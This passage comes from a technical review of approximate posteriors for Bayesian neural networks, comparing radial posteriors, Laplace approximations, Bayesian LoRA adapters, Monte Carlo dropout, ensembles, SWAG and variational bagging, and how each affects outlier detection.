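so $\log\frac{C(w)}{1-C(w)}$ equals $\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$, and its average over $q$ is the KL divergence. This works when the two distributions overlap. After some training, a network's weights look nothing like draws from the prior, and any competent classifier separates them perfectly. For a ratio of 1,000 nats it would have to output a probability that differs from 1 by $e^{-1000}$, and no finite sample can teach it that.

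In *Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2017), the classifier estimate failed, and the proposed method, Bayes by Hypernet, relies on distances between nearest neighbours instead. The idea is that samples lie close together where a density is high. Draw $n$ weight vectors from $q$ and $m$ from the prior. For each sample of $q$, let $\rho_i$ be the distance to the nearest other sample of $q$, and $\nu_i$ the distance to the nearest prior sample. A standard estimate for $d$ weights is

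$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\approx\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i}+\log\frac{m}{n-1}.$$

With 100 weights and prior samples twice as far away as samples of $q$, the first term is about 69 nats. The factor $d$ magnifies errors, so a 1% error in the distance ratios changes the estimate by one nat for 100 weights and by 10,000 nats for a million. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the weights, the samples of $q$ lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the true divergence from the prior is infinite. The estimate stays finite only because the number of samples is finite.

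Bayes by Hypernet therefore allows $q$ to take more varied shapes but lacks a reliable objective. The paper presents this freedom as a remedy for the limited flexibility of earlier variational methods and reports competitive accuracy on MNIST and a five-class version of CIFAR.

### Radial posteriors and the soap bubble

Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that sampling causes the trouble with mean-field Gaussians in large networks. The density of a Gaussian is highest at its mean, but in many dimensions almost no samples land there. The volume at distance $r$ from the mean grows as $r^{D-1}$ while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, and their product peaks sharply near $\sigma\sqrt D$, so most samples lie in a thin shell called the "soap bubble". A $3\times3$ convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, so if they all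 have the same $\sigma$, nearly every sample lies between about $190\sigma$ and $194\sigma$ from the mean. Two samples are typically $270\sigma$ apart. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such distant samples give very different gradients, which prevents training from fitting the data once $q$ becomes broad.

Their alternative keeps the means and scales of Bayes by Backprop but changes the noise of each layer:

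$$w=\mu+\sigma\odot\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\varepsilon\|}\,r,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad r\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The direction is uniform, as before, but the distance is now often close to zero. The entropy is $\sum_i\log\sigma_i$ plus a constant, the same form as for a Gaussian, and the rest of the KL term is an average over samples. The cost is still proportional to the number of weights.

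In a radial posterior, the weights of a layer are dependent because they share $r$, but they remain uncorrelated because every sign pattern of the noise is equally likely. In the two-weight regression, this posterior has no covariance term, gives both inputs the same function variance when the two scales are equal, and has an outlier AUC of 0.5. It addresses noisy training but does not restore the lost correlation. Removing the soap bubble can also make the approximation worse. The exact posterior of a linear regression with thousands of weights is Gaussian and has a soap bubble, so in that case the radial family moves away from the exact posterior.

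The main experiment used networks of about 15 million weights to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The AUC in the table measures how well a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, not how well it detects outliers. The last column shows a model's performance on the images that remain after it refers the 30% it is least sure about to a human expert.

| Method | AUC on all images | AUC after 30% referral |
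|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Mean-field Gaussian with ad hoc adjustments | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Radial posterior | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Dropout | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Ensemble of three radial networks | 94.5% | 98.1% |

The plain mean-field network barely learned the task, and referring its least certain cases made the result worse. Adjustments to its training closed nearly the whole gap with the radial network. Referral then improved both networks by 2.5 points, so their uncertainties were about equally useful. The radial posterior's advantage is that it needed no such adjustments. It was also almost perfectly calibrated, whereas dropout and the ensemble of ordinary networks were overconfident.

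Farquhar and colleagues also call dropout and ensembles overconfident in another sense, because these methods give nearly every possible setting of the weights a probability of exactly zero. This matters if the posterior becomes the prior for a later task, since no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. We can infer little about a method's predictions from this kind of overconfidence. For example, the ensemble of ordinary networks gained more from referral than the single radial network did, although the ensemble had three times as many weights.

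### The Laplace approximation

The oldest of these methods needs no variational training. Train an ordinary network with a penalty that corresponds to the prior, which finds a peak $\hat w$ of the posterior. Then compute the curvature of the loss at the peak and use its inverse as a covariance:

$$q(w)=\mathcal N(\hat w,H^{-1}),\qquad H=-\nabla^2\log p(w\mid D)\big|_{w=\hat w}.$$

MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992. The method does not require estimating an ELBO or a KL term, and the same calculation approximates the evidence $p(D)$, which can be used to compare models. *laplax* (2025), a JAX package, supports both posterior approximation and model comparison for networks that are already trained.

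In the two-weight regression, the log-posterior is quadratic, so the full Laplace approximation is the exact posterior and has an outlier AUC of 1. Keeping only the diagonal of $H$ gives each weight a variance of 0.19 and produces the mean-field Gaussian, whose AUC is 0.5. The Laplace approximation is less reliable for networks because it uses the curvature at only one point. Bayes by Backprop averages the curvature over $q$, so it accounts for more of the surrounding region. Mishkin and colleagues note that Laplace can do worse than variational inference when the posterior is skewed.

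The full matrix $H$ is too large for most networks. One of the two main ways to shrink it is Kronecker factorization, which approximates each layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of one matrix for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. Using the inverse of this approximation as the covariance gives a matrix-variate Gaussian with full matrices $U$ and $V$, which Louizos and Welling restricted to be diagonal. This posterior includes correlations within each layer but ignores those between layers.

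The last-layer version fixes all the earlier layers and applies the approximation only to the final one. With 512 inputs and 10 classes, that layer has 5,120 weights apart from the biases, and their full covariance matrix has about 26 million entries, which is manageable. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of values entering the last layer and $\Sigma$ the covariance for one class, the function variance of that class's score is

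$$\mathbb V_q[f(x)]=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x).$$

This is Bayesian linear regression on learned features, and it has the limits of those features. If the earlier layers map a letter to the same $\phi(x)$ as a digit, no covariance in the last layer can tell them apart. (For ReLU networks, a Gaussian of this kind does bring some guarantee against overconfidence very far from the data.)

Gillis and Trappenberg describe last-layer variants of the Laplace approximation as the most practical, and cite *Laplace Redux* (2021) for scalable versions that can be added after training. Because Laplace can be added after training, it is also a cleaner test of uncertainty than the variational methods. When the prediction stays centred on the trained network, any change in outlier AUC comes from the added covariance, not from a better or worse fit.

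### Bayesian adapters for language models

Storing a variance for every weight in a large language model adds billions of parameters, so most recent work treats only the weights of a small adapter as uncertain. Low-rank adaptation adds a product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Laplace-LoRA trains this adapter normally and then fits a Laplace approximation to it. *BLoB* (2024) learns the means and variances together by backpropagation, using Flipout to reduce gradient noise.

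BLoB treats the entries of $A$ as independent Gaussians and the entries of $B$ as fixed values. For a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this gives 32,768 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The full matrix $W_0+BA$ is still Gaussian, and its entries are correlated because each random entry of $A$ affects a whole column. But each column can vary along only 8 of 4,096 independent directions, and the posterior has zero variance along the others.

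These correlations are also of a different kind from those in the two-weight regression. They connect weights that lead from the same input to different outputs. Between inputs there are none, as the variance of one entry of $Ax$ shows:

$$\mathbb V\Big[\sum_jA_{kj}x_j\Big]=\sum_j\sigma_{kj}^2x_j^2.$$

Flipping the sign of an input leaves this unchanged, so $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ again receive the same variance. The correlations in this layer do not help separate them, though later layers may.

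In more recent results, IVON's independent Gaussians did at least as well as other Bayesian adapters, which suggests that the shape of $q$ does not limit these adapters. Calibration on questions with known answers does not show whether a model can detect a prompt unlike anything in its fine-tuning data.

### Bayes by Backprop as a common baseline

Three of the papers compare a richer posterior with Bayes by Backprop on MNIST, which seems to allow a ranking.

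| Richer posterior | Network | Prior of the baseline | Baseline error | Error with richer posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-variate with pseudo-data | Two layers of 400 units | Scale mixture | 1.36% | 1.15% |
| Bayesian hypernetwork | Two layers of 800 or 1,200 units | Gaussian | 1.99% | 1.37% |
| Multiplicative normalizing flow | LeNet, convolutional | Gaussian | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The richer posterior has the lower error in all three comparisons, but the baseline varies by more than any of the gains. Louizos and Welling (2016) took their baseline from the results Blundell and colleagues published for the scale mixture prior. The hypernetwork paper's baseline of 1.99% equals the published result for 800 units with a Gaussian prior. The scale mixture prior at the same width gave 1.34%, which is three fewer errors per 10,000 images than the hypernetwork made. Part of the hypernetwork's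 gain also does not come from flexibility, since making only the lengths random, with independent Gaussians, lowered the error from 1.99% to 1.72%. The flow paper's comparison, which shows a gain of about 20 images, is the fairest of the three because its baseline was trained for that paper with the same network and prior.

The results on notMNIST are even harder to combine. Krueger and colleagues report a true outlier AUC but include no mean-field network, so their table cannot show what the flexible distribution added. Louizos and Welling (2017) plot the entropy on letters and find the flow more uncertain than the mean-field Gaussian. *Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* turns the same kind of plot into one number, the area under the curve, and finds the opposite order:

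| Posterior | Area under the entropy curve on notMNIST |
|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.41 |
| Bayes by Hypernet | 0.48 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flow | 0.58 |

This area equals the largest possible entropy minus the average entropy on the letters, so lower values mean more uncertainty. Unlike an outlier AUC, it does not use the digits. A network that predicts 10% for every class on every input would get the best possible score but could not distinguish letters from digits. Bayes by Backprop could therefore lead because it recognises letters as unfamiliar or because it is underconfident on all inputs, as mean-field networks on MNIST often are. The plots in the flow paper have the same weakness. The reversal between the two papers suggests that tuning, such as the caps on the standard deviations, affects this measure at least as much as the family of $q$ does.

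These papers do not show that a more flexible $q$ reliably improves outlier AUC, because none of them reports AUC for both a mean-field and a richer posterior trained on the same network with the same prior and tuning. Replacing Bayes by Backprop with IVON raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 by one or two points with the same variational family. The evidence that flexibility helps is better for error and likelihood, though some of the gains were over badly fitted baselines. For calibration, the cleanest comparison is between diagonal and low-rank SWAG, where adding correlations roughly halved the calibration error on ImageNet.

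These results have two possible explanations. One, from *Liberty or Depth*, is that deep networks hardly need correlated weights. The other is that several of these families add flexibility that doesn't help in the two-weight regression. Radial noise leaves the weights uncorrelated, and BLoB doesn't correlate weights on different inputs. Pseudo-data, SLANG and the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation do correlate those weights, so they are better candidates for a controlled test of outlier AUC.

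## Dropout, ensembles and mixtures as approximate posteriors

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles do not learn variances or covariances. Dropout gets its spread from random masks and an ensemble from repeated training, so both need little more than ordinary training code. However, that spread may not closely resemble the posterior's. In the two-weight regression, an ensemble can match the exact function variance or have none at all, depending on small details of training.

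### Monte Carlo dropout

Ordinary dropout acts only during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on for predictions too and average $T$ passes through the network, each with a fresh mask. They interpret the masks as draws from a variational posterior in which a layer's weight matrix is

$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1,\dots,z_K),\qquad z_j\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p).$$

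Training learns the matrix $M$, and $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. Dropping unit $j$ sets all of column $j$ to zero, so the weights leaving a unit vary together. With a normal prior of variance $1/\ell^2$ on each weight, the negative ELBO per training example is approximately, up to a constant,

$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\hat w_n)+\sum_i\frac{p_i\ell^2}{2N}\|M_i\|^2,$$

where $\hat w_n$ are the weights under one random mask and $i$ runs over the layers. This is the usual dropout loss plus weight decay, so any network trained that way already has a fitted $q$. It needs no extra parameters, but each prediction takes $T$ passes.

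A $q$ made of separate points has no density, so its KL divergence from a normal prior is infinite. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) argues that this leaves the objective undefined. Replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian of width $\sigma$ adds $-\log\sigma$ to the KL term for every weight. This addition grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, but it is constant in $M$, so training can ignore it. The value of the ELBO is then meaningless, so one cannot use it to compare dropout with a mean-field Gaussian. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) identifies a worse problem in a variant with Gaussian noise. The variant's prior generally leads to a posterior that does not integrate to one, so $q$ has nothing to approximate.

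### A spread that need not shrink with more data

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but a model with one weight shows the same fault with fresh data. Let each observation be $w$ plus noise of variance 1, with a very wide prior on $w$, and suppose that $n$ observations average 2. The posterior variance is about $1/n$. Dropout with $p=0.9$ learns $M=2$ and has variance

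$$0.9\times0.1\times2^2=0.36,$$

whether $n$ is 10 or 10,000. If the observations averaged zero, its variance would be zero after a single one.

The usual reply is that the rate should depend on the data. Users can tune it on held-out examples, and a year before the criticism Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had already shown how to learn it by gradient descent. If the rate can change, the KL term must include the entropy of the masks, which favours a drop rate $d$ of 0.5. More data make the likelihood term dominate and push $d$ towards zero. Since a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, they replace it with a smooth version,

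$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{d}{1-d}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For a small temperature $t$, $\tilde z$ is nearly always close to 1, which drops the unit, or to 0, which keeps it. On data from a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread of the sampled functions shrank too.

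A spread that shrinks with more data can still shrink at the wrong speed. In the one-weight model with $n$ observations, the best drop rate $d$ satisfies $\log\frac{1-d}{d}=n\times2^2/2$. With 10 observations, this gives $d\approx2\times10^{-9}$ and a variance of about $8\times10^{-9}$, while the exact variance is 0.1. The variance was too large before the rate was learned, and is now far too small. A real layer has many units and should behave less extremely, but Osband and colleagues also point out that learning the rate doesn't guarantee how close the result will be to exact inference.

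### Many points from one weight vector

Gal and Ghahramani describe the dropout posterior as highly multimodal, which would be an advantage if its modes were different solutions. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues object in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) that one trained weight vector fixes the positions of all the modes. In the two-weight regression with dropout on the inputs, trained weights $m_1$ and $m_2$ give modes at $(m_1,m_2)$, $(m_1,0)$, $(0,m_2)$ and $(0,0)$. The function variance is $p(1-p)(m_1^2+m_2^2)$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the outlier AUC is 0.5, as it was for a mean-field Gaussian.

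Le Folgoc and colleagues also fitted dropout to a regression with ten weights. It produced 1,024 possible functions, none of which was the true one. Giving the true function zero probability does not necessarily make the predictions poor, and the positions of the modes matter more. The dropout approximation has many modes even when the true posterior has only one, and it has no separate parameters for finding a second mode when the posterior has two.

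### What a single mode leaves out

Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows grass and every photograph of a camel shows sand. One network may learn the shape of the animal and another the colour of the ground. Both fit the data, and they can lie at separate peaks of the posterior. If $q$ covers only the shape network's peak, it predicts "cow" with high confidence for a cow on sand. If $q$ covers both peaks equally, and each network gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, the average prediction for the same photograph is 50–50 and the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

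Variational inference is penalized only slightly for fitting one peak of the posterior and missing the rest. If the posterior has $K$ equal, well-separated peaks and $q$ matches one of them perfectly, the reverse KL divergence is only $\log K$, or 4.6 nats for a hundred peaks. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover several peaks would have a much higher divergence, because it would also cover the regions between them, where the posterior is close to zero. Many of the missed peaks do not matter, because they represent the same network with its hidden units reordered. Missing the others is serious only if they give different predictions on inputs where the training data do not determine the answer.

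### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of $K$ copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. It needs $K$ times as much memory as a single network, and $K$ times as much computation for training and prediction.

Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, give the case for calling this variational inference. They treat the ensemble as a mixture of $K$ very narrow Gaussians centred on the trained weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$. Under a normal prior with variance $1/\lambda$, the KL term becomes

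$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda\|w_k\|^2-\log K+R+\text{constant},$$

where $R$ penalises members that overlap. For very narrow Gaussians, $R$ vanishes as soon as the members differ at all. Maximising the ELBO then amounts to training each network separately with weight decay, which is common practice anyway.

The formula also shows that the ELBO rewards diversity only weakly. A ten-member ensemble gains $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats when its members have different network weights, even if they all compute nearly the same function. Any useful diversity comes from the random starts. Weighting the members equally also departs from Bayes' rule. For components that do not overlap, the ELBO is highest when each component's mixture weight is proportional to the exponential of its own ELBO. If one member's ELBO is 10 nats below another's, its mixture weight should be about 0.00005 times the other's.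 Equal weighting may well help outlier detection, since the correct mixture weights would often leave only one member with any influence.

Critics point to cases in which all the members agree. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2018) mentions a counterexample of this kind by Gal, and the two-weight regression is another. Weight decay, which represents the prior in the Bayesian interpretation, removes the uncertainty in this regression by giving the loss a single minimum. Every member reaches it, so the function variance is zero everywhere. Without weight decay, training on examples at $(1,1)$ changes only the sum of the weights, so each member keeps the difference it started with. If the starting weights come from the prior, the variance at $(1,-1)$ is then 3.8, which is exactly right.

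Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, describe an alternative to the Bayesian interpretation that treats the ensemble members as a credal set, a set of plausible predictions with no probabilities attached. One measure of ignorance is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy of any mixture of the members. Suppose nine members give a class probability 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.1. The Bayesian disagreement is 0.21 bits and the credal gap is 0.53 bits. With 99 members against one, the disagreement falls to 0.02 bits but the credal gap stays the same. A credal score is therefore more sensitive to a single outlying member, whether its prediction is informative or the result of poor training.

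### Anchored ensembles and random priors

Pearce and colleagues keep weight decay but pull each member towards its own random anchor $a_k$ instead of towards zero. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $s^2$, member $k$ minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\big(y_n-f_w(x_n)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\|w-a_k\|^2.$$

The members' predictions agree where the data determine the function and differ elsewhere because their anchors differ. Osband and colleagues proved that in linear regression with normal noise, each member is an exact draw from the posterior if its anchor is drawn from the prior and it is trained on its own copy of the targets with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The table gives the function variances for the two-weight regression with an unlimited number of members.

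| Method | At $(1,1)$ | At $(1,-1)$ | Outlier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ensemble without weight decay, started from the prior | 0 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Anchored ensemble, original targets | 0.01 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Anchored ensemble, noisy targets | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1 |

Anchoring alone gives the correct variance at the outlier but only one nineteenth of the correct variance at the ordinary input. One could instead widen the anchors, but their variance along the direction $(1,1)$ would have to be 19 times the prior's. Choosing that factor for a network requires knowing the posterior's covariance in advance.

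Pearce and colleagues prove that anchoring recovers the posterior if the likelihood is Gaussian as a function of the weights, the prior is normal, and training always finds the best weights. They show that the first condition holds exactly for the final layer, and that the ensemble approaches the corresponding Gaussian process as the width and number of networks increase. In a finite network with trainable hidden layers, the likelihood is not Gaussian in the weights, and training may stop at a local optimum. Small ensembles also give imprecise variance estimates. With ten members and normally distributed outputs, the standard error is 47% of the true variance.

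Osband and colleagues prefer to randomize the function by making each ensemble member the sum of a trainable network and a fixed, untrained one. The trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part at the training data. This helps when all the observed outputs are the same. If an agent has never received a reward, the members of a plain ensemble can all learn to predict zero everywhere, and so agree even in places the agent has never visited. The fixed networks make this agreement unlikely.

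In their reinforcement-learning experiments, random prior functions clearly beat both ensembles without a prior and ensembles with anchored weights. Pearce and colleagues found that anchoring did no better than a regular ensemble at balancing a pole on a cart, and suggest that a noiseless task leaves little room for improvement. Rewards in that task are also frequent, so an agent can learn it without exploring unfamiliar states much.

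### SWAG, MultiSWAG and other mixtures

SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the width of a peak from a single training run. Late in training, it keeps the step size fairly large so that the weights wander around a good solution, and records their mean $\bar w$ and variances $v$. It also stores the last $R$ deviations from the mean as the columns of a matrix $D$. The approximation is

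$$q(w)=\mathcal N\!\left(\bar w,\ \tfrac12\,\mathrm{diag}(v)+\tfrac{1}{2(R-1)}DD^\top\right).$$

With $R=20$, this requires storing 22 numbers per weight. Each sampled network needs its own forward pass, and a network with batch normalisation also needs a pass over training data to reset its statistics. The width of $q$ depends on the step size, since larger steps spread the weights more widely, so it may not match the width that the prior and likelihood imply.

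MultiSWAG, proposed by Wilson and Izmailov in 2020, runs SWAG from several random starts and mixes the resulting Gaussians. This captures the spread within each peak, which a deep ensemble misses. Le Folgoc and colleagues instead fit mixtures of low-rank Gaussians directly to the ELBO. This requires computing each sample's density under all $K$ components, because the logarithm of a mixture does not split into separate terms. Their software supports such mixtures, but they report numbers only for single Gaussians, where fitting can already go wrong. On the ten-weight regression, the forward divergence from the exact posterior was 3.2 nats for a mean-field Gaussian, 1.7 with one low-rank direction, 4.2 with four and 0.8 with ten. The fits did not steadily improve as directions were added, even though the larger families contain the smaller ones.

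### Variational bagging

*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) captures correlations between weights by averaging mean-field posteriors fitted to different bootstrap samples. The method draws $M$ examples with replacement from the $n$ training examples, fits a mean-field posterior to them, repeats this $B$ times and averages the posteriors into a mixture. The weights are independent within each fit, but their means vary together from one sample to the next. If two weights compensate for each other, a sample that raises the mean of one tends to lower the mean of the other, so the mixture has a negative correlation between them.

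Fan and colleagues prove that with bootstrap samples the size of the dataset ($M=n$), a correct model and enough data, the covariance of the bagged posterior is the sum of the mean-field and exact posterior covariances. Their example estimates the two means of correlated normal data. In units of $1/n$, the exact posterior has variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while the mean-field fit has variances of 0.75 and no covariance. Bagging therefore gives variances of 1.75 and the correct covariance of 0.5. Fan and colleagues say that the variances double and recommend halving them, but here that would give 0.875 instead of 1. Subtracting the mean-field covariance from the bagged covariance gives the exact posterior covariance.

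The theorem requires the data to inform every direction in weight space, and the two-weight regression doesn't meet this condition. Resampling nine examples at $(1,1)$ changes the fitted sum of the weights but not their difference. If the nine outputs have a variance of 1.9, bagging raises the function variance at $(1,1)$ from 0.38 to about 0.57 and leaves it at 0.38 at $(1,-1)$. The model now appears more certain at the outlier, $(1,-1)$, than at the ordinary input, and the AUC falls from 0.5 to 0. ReLU networks also violate the condition, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function.

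Bagging may still help networks in practice. In six regression experiments with heavy-tailed noise, Fan and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals covered 92.9% to 93.8% of the observed outputs with ordinary variational inference, and 94.6% to 95.7% with ten bagged fits. They measured coverage on the original data, not on outliers.

### What several modes add on outliers

The disagreement of a mixture is the sum of the average disagreement within its components and the disagreement between the components' average predictions. Additional modes supply the between-component part, which cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ equally weighted components, or 2.3 bits for five. This part improves the outlier AUC only if the components differ more on outliers than on ordinary inputs, as they did on the cow on sand. Components that have all learned the same shortcut will make the same wrong prediction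 on an outlier.

A fair test must also account for cost, which differs widely.

| Method | Training runs | Stored numbers per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 |
| Deep or anchored ensemble | $K$ | $K$ |
| SWAG with $R=20$ | 1 | 22 |
| MultiSWAG with $R=20$ | $K$ | $22K$ |
| Mixture of $K$ Gaussians of rank $r$ | $K$ components, fitted jointly | $K(r+2)$ |
| Variational bagging | $B$ | $2B$ |

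An anchored ensemble needs its anchors only during training, while random prior functions add a second, untrained network to each member. The rank-1 mixtures of Dusenberry and colleagues use much less memory than the other mixtures because their components share most of the weights.

In 2022, Balabanov and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble that used the same computation at test time. Each had 50 separately trained 20-layer networks and made 50 forward passes per prediction. MultiSWA uses only the average weights from each SWAG-style run. The dropout ensemble trains every member with dropout and draws one mask per member for each prediction.

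| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | Outlier detection | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.8% | 0.028 | 83.7% | 62.8% | 0.157 | 71.5% |
| MultiSWA | 88.5% | 0.051 | 83.0% | 61.9% | 0.164 | 71.6% |
| Dropout | 90.8% | 0.057 | 85.5% | 68.5% | 0.124 | 73.5% |

Dropout improved outlier detection by about two points over the plain ensemble, but it also raised accuracy by 2.0 and 5.7 points, so the gain may come from more accurate classifiers rather than more informative disagreement among them. On CIFAR-10, it doubled the calibration error. Balabanov and colleagues tuned the dropout rates to match samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo rather than to get the best scores. All three ensembles can cover up to 50 modes, so the comparison shows the effect of adding dropout to an ensemble, but not how much an ensemble improves on a single network.

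Comparisons between single-mode methods and ensembles usually favour the ensemble, but seldom give both the same compute. In *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024), an ensemble had about a third of the error of Monte Carlo dropout and an eighth of that of variational inference, but it required training 40 networks. These figures measure prediction error, not outlier detection. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from their survey that methods covering several modes consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, but they also place some single-network methods in the top tier for outlier detection. Those methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's learned features, and they use a fraction of an ensemble's compute.

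## Detecting outliers from predictive uncertainty

The choice of posterior affects outlier detection only through the score that a detector computes from the sampled networks. Most detectors built on Bayesian networks follow the same steps:

1. Train the network on ordinary data.
2. Draw $M$ sets of weights from $q$, and run each new input through all $M$ networks.
3. Turn the $M$ predictions into one uncertainty score.
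4. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Computing the AUC doesn't require a threshold, but using a detector does, and users usually have only ordinary inputs with which to set one. Setting the threshold just below the 50th-highest score among 1,000 held-out ordinary inputs flags 50 of them, so it should flag about 5% of later ordinary inputs. The share of outliers it will catch is unknown in advance. Setting a threshold to catch 95% of outliers instead requires a sample of outliers.

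### What each score misses

The three usual outlier scores for a classifier are one minus the confidence, the predictive entropy and the disagreement. The table shows how they rank four inputs for ten sampled networks and ten classes. Entropy and disagreement are in bits.

| Input | Predictions of the ten networks | One minus confidence | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit that could be a 1 or a 7 | All give 1 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
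| Outlier A | All give one class 0.5 and split the rest evenly among the other nine | 0.5 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Outlier B | Nine give one class a probability of 1, and the tenth gives another class 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Outlier C | All give the same class a probability of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outlier A ranks above the ambiguous digit only by entropy, and outlier B only by disagreement. No score detects outlier C. Disagreement cannot exceed entropy, so an outlier with almost no entropy also has almost no disagreement.

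With two classes, confidence and entropy rank inputs the same way, because both depend only on how far the prediction is from 50–50. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses confidence to detect outliers in two-class problems, after rescaling the top probability $\hat p$ to $1+\log_2\hat p$. This rescaling preserves the order of the inputs, so it does not change the AUC. In regression, the usual score is the standard deviation of the prediction.

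### Held-out classes, other datasets and corrupted inputs

Leaving a class out of training produces outliers that closely resemble ordinary inputs, such as a 4 shown to a network trained only on the other nine digits. Outliers from another dataset, such as letters or house numbers, are usually easier to detect. In both cases, none of the classes the network can choose is correct.

A blurred photograph of a cat also comes from a different distribution, but it still has a correct label. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore evaluate corrupted inputs separately from new datasets, checking whether confidence falls with accuracy as the corruption gets stronger. A detector that flagged every blurred cat would have an excellent AUC, but the alarms would be unnecessary if the network still classified the cats correctly.

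The distribution of the inputs can also shift without any single input looking unusual. In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang (2025) propose a significance test to detect such shifts. For each input and sampled network, they weight each connection by the size of the signal it carries. They keep only the strongest connections that link all the units in two neighbouring layers, and measure how much the weights of these connections vary across sampled networks. The test compares the distribution of this measure over a group of new inputs with its distribution over ordinary ones. It can therefore detect a group with unusually low uncertainty, which a threshold on high scores would miss, but it cannot identify which inputs in the group are outliers.

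### Four known and four unknown classes

In *Known Unknowns*, Oliveira, Tabacof and Valle (2016) tested Bayes by Backprop on held-out classes. They trained networks on four of the ten classes in MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used four others as outliers. They drew 20 splits at random and trained five times on each, for 100 replications. On MNIST they compared ordinary maximum-likelihood training, dropout, Bayes by Backprop with separate weights for each example, and a less compute-intensive version that draws the weights once per minibatch.

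They did not put a threshold on a single score. They trained a linear classifier to separate known from unknown classes, using uncertainty measures as its inputs. An ordinary network supplied only its entropy. A Bayesian network supplied four measures based on 100 weight samples:

- the mean of the sampled networks' entropies
- the standard deviation of those entropies
- the entropy of the averaged prediction
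- the standard deviation of the class probabilities, averaged over the classes

On MNIST, all three Bayesian methods had significantly higher AUCs than maximum likelihood and did not differ significantly from one another. The accuracy of all four methods was 0.991 or 0.992, so better classification does not explain their higher AUCs. Drawing the weights once per minibatch made training about ten times faster with no visible loss in detection, even though it made the gradients noisier.

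The comparison still gives the Bayesian networks an advantage, because their detector had four inputs instead of one. It was also trained on examples of the unknown classes, so it could learn which combination of measures worked best on them. The AUC therefore shows how much information the uncertainty measures contained, but not how well someone with no outliers to train on could have used it.

Oliveira and colleagues found no significant differences between methods on CIFAR-10, where they did not run the standard version of Bayes by Backprop. They nevertheless conclude that Bayesian networks beat the ordinary network "in all cases", which their results do not support. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the methods are equal. The statistical model does not account for which classes were held out, so differences between easy and hard splits add to the noise. Oliveira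 and colleagues suspect that overlap between classes hid any advantage, since many photographs share backgrounds such as sky or lawn.

In further runs, Oliveira and colleagues used the two remaining classes as a third group and trained the networks to give all known classes equal probability on inputs from this group. This training affected the AUC more than the choice of method did. It requires suitable outliers before training, which the researchers consider unrealistic for many applications.

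### Tiny disagreement can still raise alarms

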